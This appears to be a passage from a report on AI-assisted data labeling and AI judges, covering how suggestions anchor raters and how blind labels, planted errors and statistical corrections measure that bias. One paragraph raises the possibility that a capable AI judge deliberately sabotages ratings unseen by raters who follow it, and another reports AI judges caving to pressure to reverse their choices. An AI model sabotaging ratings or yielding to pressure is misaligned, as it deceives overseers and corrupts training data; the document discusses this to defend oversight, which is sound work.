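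Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they were shown a poor earlier evaluation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.4. Texts needed a score of 4 to pass, and Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a closer test of GPT-4.1, earlier scores of 1 and 3.9 had similar effects, so the mere presence of a poor evaluation may have mattered more than how low the score was. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may be less affected.

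The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real messages that an older classifier had sorted into three categories. People had labeled the same messages, so the researchers could tell when the classifier was wrong. For 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6% of the time when it saw no label and 11.3% of the time when it saw the wrong one. For another 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves. GPT-4.1 switched to that label in 10% of the cases it had judged correctly without it.

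The anchoring strength δ is 0.46 for the classifier's own mistakes, higher than for most of the image sets that people labeled, but only 0.08 for the wrong labels that the researchers assigned. A real system's mistakes are presumably more plausible than assigned ones, and GPT-4.1 made 66% of the same mistakes without seeing the classifier's labels. An AI reviewer is therefore most easily misled by mistakes it already tends to make.

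Other cues can sway AI judges more than they sway people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labels attributing passages to a person or an AI shifted people's choices by 14 percentage points toward passages labeled as human-written, and shifted AI models' choices by 34 points.

Wu tested whether 15 AI judges would stand by their own choices. When Wu calmly told each judge that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected, nine almost always corrected the error, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead stated their choice correctly and then pressed them to change it, the typical judge did so 91% of the time.

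AI judges have an important advantage over people, because a developer can delete the earlier score from the prompt and get a fresh judgment from the same model, while a person can't choose to forget a suggestion. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt. A warning to ignore it removed the measured loss of accuracy on the messages but did not help in a test with numerical scores.

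Deleting the suggestion stops the first judgment from directly influencing the second, but the model still has the same training and blind spots, as GPT-4.1's repeated mistakes illustrate. To find those blind spots, a developer has to compare the model's judgments with those from another source.

### Checking the judge and asking people what they want

The evidence that AI judges are better than raters itself depends on independent judgment. Google DeepMind could measure its AI's accuracy only because trained fact-checkers had judged the same sentences. Chandra and colleagues could tell that Astra was right because specialists had worked out answers, compared them and rechecked their calculations. Some of the specialists had used AI tools, but their disagreement with Astra still exposed the errors in their answers. If they had copied Astra's answers, the answer key would have been more accurate,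 but no one would have had evidence of that.

A check can come from something other than a person. A calculation by a different method can expose a mistake in physics, and an experiment can answer a question whose answer no rater knows. For factual questions, it matters most that the check doesn't repeat the judge's errors, and a carefully written program may do better than a tired crowd worker.

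Preferences are different, because what people want is part of what makes an answer good. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. This is right in the sense that a model that predicts users will like an answer they dislike has made a mistake, however well it reasoned. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares the qualities that language models associate with popular answers with how real users respond on online platforms. It finds that AI preferences can be consistent with one another without matching users' behavior, and that they may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation. Clicks and likes are real human reactions, though they are an imperfect measure of what people value.

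The argument is weaker than it seems for hired raters, though, because the definition gives people authority only over their own preferences. A rater usually judges answers to someone else's question and has to guess what that person would want. An AI system could well guess better, particularly if it has learned from millions of users.

Even people's reports of their own choices can be unreliable. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps and often justified the answer they had rejected. Their choices agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of their preferences were probably weak. Even a label made without the assistant's influence may not record much of a preference on such pairs.

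When people's preferences are unstable, that is a reason to ask them more carefully. It doesn't give an AI judge a better source of truth, because the judge's predictions also have to match what people prefer on reflection. Preferences also change, and *Human-AI Complementarity* considers it unlikely that AI will work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

The same paper says a capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that. If a developer suspects an AI judge of sabotage, labels from raters who routinely follow its advice provide little evidence of whether it is doing so.

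### Why a few independent labels can be enough

AI feedback can replace most of the human labels that a reward model learns from, but some independent human labels are still needed to check that the feedback is good. Separating how many human labels training needs from whether some must be independent resolves much of the disagreement.

Suppose a developer suspects that an assistant favors confident answers, and collects 100 blind labels on pairs like A and B, where the more confident answer is worse. Blind raters would choose the confident answer about 38% of the time, give or take ten percentage points, compared with 62% for assisted raters. The 100 blind labels are therefore enough to reveal the problem, whether the project has ten thousand assisted labels or ten million.

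The developer would have to keep those 100 labels separate. If they were pooled with the others, they would have almost no effect on the reward model, since blind labels would have to make up more than half of the pool to restore B's lead. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) takes this approach further by treating the human labels as a clean sample and using them to correct for the bias in a set of AI labels, which works better than mixing the two.

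*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that a limited amount of human work can help produce a strong reward model. Its developers started with about a million pairs of answers, some labeled by people and the rest by language models that saw similar human-labeled pairs as examples. They used the human labels to find the kinds of pairs the reward model got wrong and to select more like them. A second stage filtered tens of millions more pairs with no human involvement. The largest resulting reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, and the developers' tests confirmed that the human labels contributed to its performance.

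The raters could use chatbots, so those human labels were not blind. The project is good evidence that a developer can manage with relatively few human labels, but it doesn't show how many of them must be independent.

A small sample can detect a bias that affects many answers of a known kind, but 100 randomly chosen labels will contain, on average, only one example of a mistake that occurs in 1% of cases. The raters also need to be able to recognize the mistake, and they must not share the bias. If blind raters favor confident answers as much as the assistant does, comparing their labels with the assistant's won't reveal that bias.

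Independent judgments are also most expensive where AI systems are furthest ahead. Astra's solutions in *TheoPhysEval* cost less than $3 each on average. A hundred independent solutions could take specialists up to a hundred days in total, and judging by the original answer key, some would be wrong.

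## How to keep and measure independent human judgment

A small set of labels can reveal an AI assistant's bias, but only if the raters who made them were not influenced by the assistant. Projects can collect such labels in several ways, and can also measure how much the assistant influenced the other raters.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The simplest safeguard is to show the assistant's label only after the rater has answered alone and the software has saved the answer.

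*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which raters label what a short sentence reveals about its speaker. For example, "We are boys" gets the labels "male" and "child". One trained rater per language labels the sentences alone. A senior expert then checks a random sample, along with some of the sentences on which the rater and a language model disagree, and keeps the rater's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

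The model's labels are useful at this later stage because they can reveal omissions. Duolingo's older labels rarely assigned an attribute wrongly, but for most attributes they missed many of the sentences that should have had it, often around half. The model identified some of these, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which implies that the speaker is vegetarian. The share of omissions is probably lower in ordinary data, because the team had selected sentences on which the model and the old labels disagreed.

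Gao and colleagues did not test whether the order made a difference. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often than those who saw the findings from the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. They did not take longer overall.

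Answering first therefore seems to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. If it cut the anchoring strength δ from 0.4 to 0.2, a rater who is right 80% of the time alone and has an assistant that is right 90% of the time would see their final accuracy fall from 84% to 82%. However, the project would have both a blind label and a final label for every item, and could see exactly which answers the assistant had changed. It could also save time by having the rater take a second look only at items where the rater and the assistant disagree, which in the earlier example are 260 of 1,000 comments.

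The main drawback of having raters answer before they see the AI's answer is that they must do all the work a pre-filled label would have saved. Raters who know the AI's answer is coming may also put little thought into their own. And if they see the AI's answer after every item, they will gradually learn how the AI tends to answer, which could influence their first answers on later items. Showing the AI's answers only after a whole batch would reduce that risk.

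The order also can't protect raters from influence that comes through the instructions. A rater who follows guidelines that a model helped write can reproduce the model's interpretation of the task without seeing its labels. At Duolingo, GPT-4o helped experts expand the labeling guidelines before anyone relabeled the sentences. The experts reviewed its suggestions and decided what to keep, so the new guidelines may well be better, but they changed many labels. For speaker gender, agreement between the old and new labels (kappa) was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese.

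### Hiding the suggestion on a random share of items

If a project can't afford to have raters answer everything first, it can hide the suggestion on a random share of items. The assistant still labels those items, but raters don't see the result. The project can then compare how often blind raters choose the hidden label, p, with how often other raters choose the label they are shown, A. Rearranging the acceptance model gives the anchoring strength:

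δ = (A − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose a project has 10,000 items and hides the suggestion on 500 of them. Raters who don't see the suggestion choose the assistant's label 70% of the time, and raters who see it choose that label 82% of the time. δ is then (0.82 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.4. With 500 blind labels, the 70% has a margin of error of about four points, so δ could plausibly be between 0.31 and 0.47. With 100 blind labels, the range would be 0.14 to 0.54.

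A better assistant makes δ harder to measure. If blind raters chose the assistant's label 95% of the time and raters who saw it chose it 97% of the time, δ would again be 0.4, but with 500 blind labels the range would be about 0.03 to 0.57. Only about 25 of the blind labels would differ from the assistant's, and nearly all the information about whether raters would have given in comes from those 25.

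The extra time needed to label some items without suggestions depends on how much time suggestions save. If they halve the time per item, hiding them on 5% of items adds 5% to the total time. It would add about 15% for the plankton rater who needed 51 minutes without suggestions and 13 with them.

The software has to choose at random which items people label blind. Many projects send people the items on which the AI is least confident and use those labels to adjust the AI's other judgments. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) does this for search results. This can be a good use of a small budget, but raters' disagreement with the AI on the hardest items is a poor measure of its errors on the rest. Raters also shouldn't be able to choose which items they label blind, since they would probably pick the easy ones.

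Labels made without AI suggestions are also the right ones for scoring a model. If the assistant agrees with these blind raters on 80% of 500 items, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Thousands of assisted labels would give a much smaller margin of error, but the score would be inflated because the raters had seen the assistant's suggestions.

Hiding the suggestion doesn't guarantee an independent label, because a rater may still paste the item into a private chatbot. Someone who has reviewed an assistant's labels for weeks may also have learned to label the way it does. A project could check for this by keeping some raters who never see suggestions, but it would need enough of them to separate the assistant's influence from personal differences.

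### Correcting AI labels with a small blind sample

When the goal is an overall figure, such as the share of comments that are abusive, a project can let the AI label everything and use blind labels only to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, with examples such as estimating deforestation from satellite images. For a share, the calculation is

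corrected share = AI's share on all items − (AI's share on the blind items − people's share on the blind items)

Suppose the AI marks 31% of 10,000 comments as abusive. On a random sample of 500 of them, it marks 30%, while people who haven't seen its labels mark 22%. The AI's figure is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 31 − 8 = 23%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the AI and the people disagree. If they disagree on 12% of the sample, the AI alone says "abusive" for 10% of the comments and the people alone say so for 2%. The difference between their labels then has a variance of 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136. The AI's own labels have a variance of 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.2139, and the 95% margin is

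1.96 × √(0.2139/10,000 + 0.1136/500) = 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 500 blind labels alone would give an estimate of 22%, with a margin of 3.6 points. To get the margin down to 3.1 without the AI, the project would need about 690 blind labels, so the AI has saved it about 190.

The estimate remains valid even if the AI is badly biased, as long as the sample is random and large enough and the AI did not learn from those 500 labels. But the margin of error widens as the AI's labels get less accurate. In this example, if the AI disagreed with people on more than about 17% of the comments, the blind sample alone would give a narrower margin. A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the AI's labels less weight when they predict people's labels poorly.

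The method fails if the people labeling the sample have seen the AI's suggestions. With a δ of 0.4, they would adopt the AI's label in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They would mark 25.2% of the sample as abusive, and the corrected estimate would rise to 26.2%. The margin would shrink to 2.5 points because they would disagree with the AI less often, and the resulting range would exclude 23%, the estimate the project would have got from blind labels.

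This kind of correction fixes the total but doesn't show which comments the AI got wrong. The corrected total is enough for a survey or for comparing two models. A reward model is trained on individual labels, so researchers have to build the correction into training, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does for preferences.

### Reversing the acceptance model

If raters have already worked with suggestions, a project can try to calculate what they would have chosen without them. Solving the acceptance model for p gives

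p = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

In the earlier plankton example, 64% of raters chose the suggested label "shrimp" and δ was 0.4. The formula gives (0.64 − 0.4)/0.6 = 40%, which matches the blind share. Dividing the other labels' shares by 0.6 recovers their blind shares too, so 27% becomes 45% for "copepod" and 9% becomes 15% for everything else.

The correction magnifies chance differences in real votes. With five raters, each additional vote for the suggestion raises A by 20 points but raises the corrected share by 33. If only one of the five accepts the suggestion, the formula gives a negative share, which the project must replace with zero. Schmarje and colleagues found that the correction improved results mainly when they had about 20 or more labels per image. With fewer, blending in information about which classes people generally confuse helped more.

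Their full method, which combines the two, removed 46% of the bias for everyday objects, 65% for turkeys, 23% for mouse bones and 20% for plankton. It removed the least bias where δ was highest, probably because they assumed a δ of 0.1 for every set of images, expecting that a real project wouldn't know the precise value.

The formula can be wrong even with a measured δ. For plankton, raters chose the suggested label 91.9% of the time, and δ was 57.8%. With these averages, the formula gives a blind share of 80.8%, but the true figure was 86.2%. The correction would have replaced an estimate 5.7 points too high with one 5.4 points too low. For mouse bones, using the measured δ cuts the error from 11.8 points to 3.2.

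Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on a much larger scale in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They relabeled four well-known image collections, two of everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC) and two of street scenes (Cityscapes and KITTI). For each object, at least 11 raters saw a box with a proposed class and either accepted the class or chose another. The proposed class came from a person who had marked the object earlier, not from an AI, so the test can't show whether raters would have deferred more to an AI.

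To measure the bias, 11 raters also labeled 1,000 random objects from each collection, and 1,000 from each group of classes in COCO, without seeing a proposed class. Each label took about twice as long without a proposal. The table gives the average share of raters who chose the proposed class.

| Images | Without the proposal | With the proposal | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
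| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The bias was strong for kitchen items and absent for KITTI, where raters chose the proposed class slightly less often when they saw the proposal. Applying the formula for δ to these averages gives an anchoring strength of about 0.63 for kitchen items and 0.17 for vehicles. A project that used a δ estimated from someone else's images could therefore easily correct for a bias it didn't have.

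The blind task also differed by mixing objects of all classes, so that raters couldn't fall into a routine of clicking the same answer. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from that routine rather than from the proposal.

For each set, the researchers tried 371 ways of adjusting the labels, including leaving them unchanged. They picked the one that worked best on half of the blind-labeled objects and tested it on the other half. The largest improvements came from a method simpler than the formula. It multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. If nine of 11 raters accept the proposal, a factor of 0.5 gives the proposed class a share of 69%, and the formula with a δ of 0.4 gives it 70%. If only four accept it, the simpler method gives 22% and the formula gives zero. The simpler method may work better because it never gives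 a share of zero to a class that several people chose.

The correction improved the labels of individual objects much less than it improved the average. For kitchen items, it reduced the excess share for the proposed class by 57%, but reduced the per-object distance between corrected and blind labels by only 9%. For Cityscapes and COCO's vehicles, it didn't clearly reduce this distance.

The whole relabeling process also did not measurably reduce the number of wrong classes. Experts judged 3.0% to 4.4% of the new class labels to be wrong, compared with 1.4% to 3.9% of the original ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The new labels did include many objects that the old ones had missed, but that improvement came from a step unrelated to the bias correction, in which Penquitt and colleagues had three people look through each image in turn for anything still unmarked.

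### Planting wrong suggestions

A high δ is harmless if the assistant is nearly always right, so a project also needs to measure how often raters catch the assistant's mistakes. To do this, it can take items whose correct labels it already knows, give some of them a wrong suggestion, and mix all the items into the ordinary work. The catch rate is the share of these wrong suggestions that raters correct.

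If raters correct 280 of 400 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of 10,000 items, it makes 500 errors, and at that catch rate about 150 of them will stay in the data. Judging a single rater this way is harder because each rater sees fewer planted errors. A rater who corrects 28 of 40 also has a catch rate of 70%, but the margin of error is 14 points.

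Some of the items with known answers should keep a correct suggestion. Otherwise, a rater who rejects every suggestion would get a perfect score for catching errors while replacing correct labels with wrong ones.

A catch rate is only as realistic as the planted errors behind it. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of the errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a project could change its catch rate greatly by choosing which errors to plant. Invented errors also tend to be too easy to catch. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, an older classifier's real mistakes influenced GPT-4.1 much more than wrong labels assigned by the researchers did. If people respond similarly, random wrong labels will make raters look far more careful than they are. Reusing the assistant's real mistakes would be better, and the blind sample is a good place to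 look for them.

Planted errors can also change the behavior they are supposed to measure. The translators who found nonsense in one document accepted fewer of the AI's marks in the next. A project might welcome this effect because it keeps people alert, especially when the assistant rarely errs. But if one item in 20 contains a planted error and only one in 100 contains a real one, raters will see far more errors than the assistant makes, and the test will probably overstate how many they would catch if none were planted.

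The project pays for each planted item without getting a new label. It also has to remove every wrong suggestion from the final dataset, including those that raters approved.

### Pointing raters to uncertain suggestions

Urging raters to be careful has done little to help them catch more errors. A warning about anchoring barely changed how often the school analysts agreed with the AI, and bonuses for accuracy had no clear effect in the emissions experiment.

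Telling raters where to look may help more. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 online workers to adjust boxes that an AI had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. Half of the workers saw plain boxes, while the other half saw boxes colored on a scale from blue to red, with redder boxes where the AI was less certain of the position.

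The researchers scored each box's fit by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. The AI's boxes scored 86.9%. Workers raised this to 88.3% with plain boxes and 89.0% with colored ones, and the colors cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

The gains are small, and the evidence for them is not very firm. The difference in quality was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the AI's boxes, although it remained significant for images on which the AI was less certain. The difference in time was significant only in a test that assumed the colors could not slow people down.

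The change in what workers did was much clearer. With plain boxes, the more uncertain the AI was about a box, the less likely workers were to edit it. With colors, they edited uncertain boxes more often and left more of the confident ones alone. That saves time if the AI's confidence is justified, but workers are also more likely to miss a badly placed box when the AI is confident in it. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues call this a risk of automation bias and suggest regularly asking people to review some of the confident boxes too.

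The trade is worthwhile only if the colors mark enough of the errors. Suppose raters catch 50% of errors without the colors. With the colors, they catch 70% of the errors in marked items and 30% of those in unmarked ones. If the colors mark 70 of 100 errors, raters catch 49 + 9 = 58. If the colors mark only 40, raters catch 28 + 18 = 46, fewer than without the colors. At these rates, the colors help only if they mark more than half of the errors. They may not mark that many, because Google DeepMind's fact-checker made slightly more than half of its errors in sentences where its confidence was high.

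A color also can't mark an object that the AI missed. The experiment scored only the boxes that the AI had drawn, so its results don't cover those objects.

### When another opinion adds nothing

Projects often respond to a doubtful label by asking more people to check it, which adds little if the checkers share a bias. Yang and colleagues propose JABER, a quality-control method that is meant to determine when to stop asking people to approve the existing label and get a fresh one instead.

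JABER assesses together whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the checks. Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right, and there is a separate 30% chance that checkers favor it for a bad reason, such as the length of an answer. Without the bias, a checker approves a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The bias raises those rates to 98% and 80%.

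After three approvals, a project that ignored the bias would be 99% confident in the label, compared with 86% if it took the bias into account. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, further checks will approve it about 80% of the time, the same rate as for a right label without the bias. A project that ignored the bias would therefore become almost certain of the wrong answer. If it took the bias into account, its confidence would settle at 78%, however many checks it paid for.

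A new label from someone who sees neither the current label nor the earlier checks can break the deadlock if the bias affects that person less. For example, if someone who is unaffected by the bias and right 80% of the time disagrees with the current label, confidence in that label falls from 78% to 47%. JABER weighs the downside of each option, including sending the item to a final arbiter or leaving it unresolved, against the harm of accepting a wrong label.

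In simulations, tracking the label and the bias together reduced the total expected cost by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. In one setting where a wrong label cost 80 times as much as a check, JABER accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a method that ignored the bias. When a wrong label cost only 20 times as much as a check, JABER accepted wrong labels in 26.4% of cases, compared with 22.1% for the other method, because further checks were no longer worth the money.

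The simulated checkers behaved exactly as JABER's formulas assumed, and the program was given the strength of each bias. The main tests outside the simulations used language models as checkers, not people. A real project would first have to estimate its raters' biases, most obviously from the blind sample. Even without the full calculation, it can apply the main lesson by paying for a blind label next instead of another approval.

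### Raters who can't judge the task

All of these methods depend on people who can recognize a good answer when they work alone. In the emissions experiment, only 21% of workers accepted the AI's correct figure for BlackBerry, because most of them misunderstood the rules. Blind labels from the same workers would probably have been wrong too. Using those blind labels to correct the AI's labels would have made the AI's labels worse, and a larger sample would only have narrowed the margin of error around the wrong figure.

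The anchoring strength, δ, can't reveal this problem because it also rises when an assistant persuades people to give up a mistake. Agreement among blind raters is not a reliable sign either, since nearly four in five workers rejected the BlackBerry figure.

A project can test its raters on items with known answers before it treats their blind labels as a standard. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues admitted only workers who could get the boxes in a practice image to overlap the correct ones by at least 90% within two attempts. Such a test depends on having correct answers. Several of the specialists' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were wrong, and testing raters against them would have excluded raters who answered correctly.
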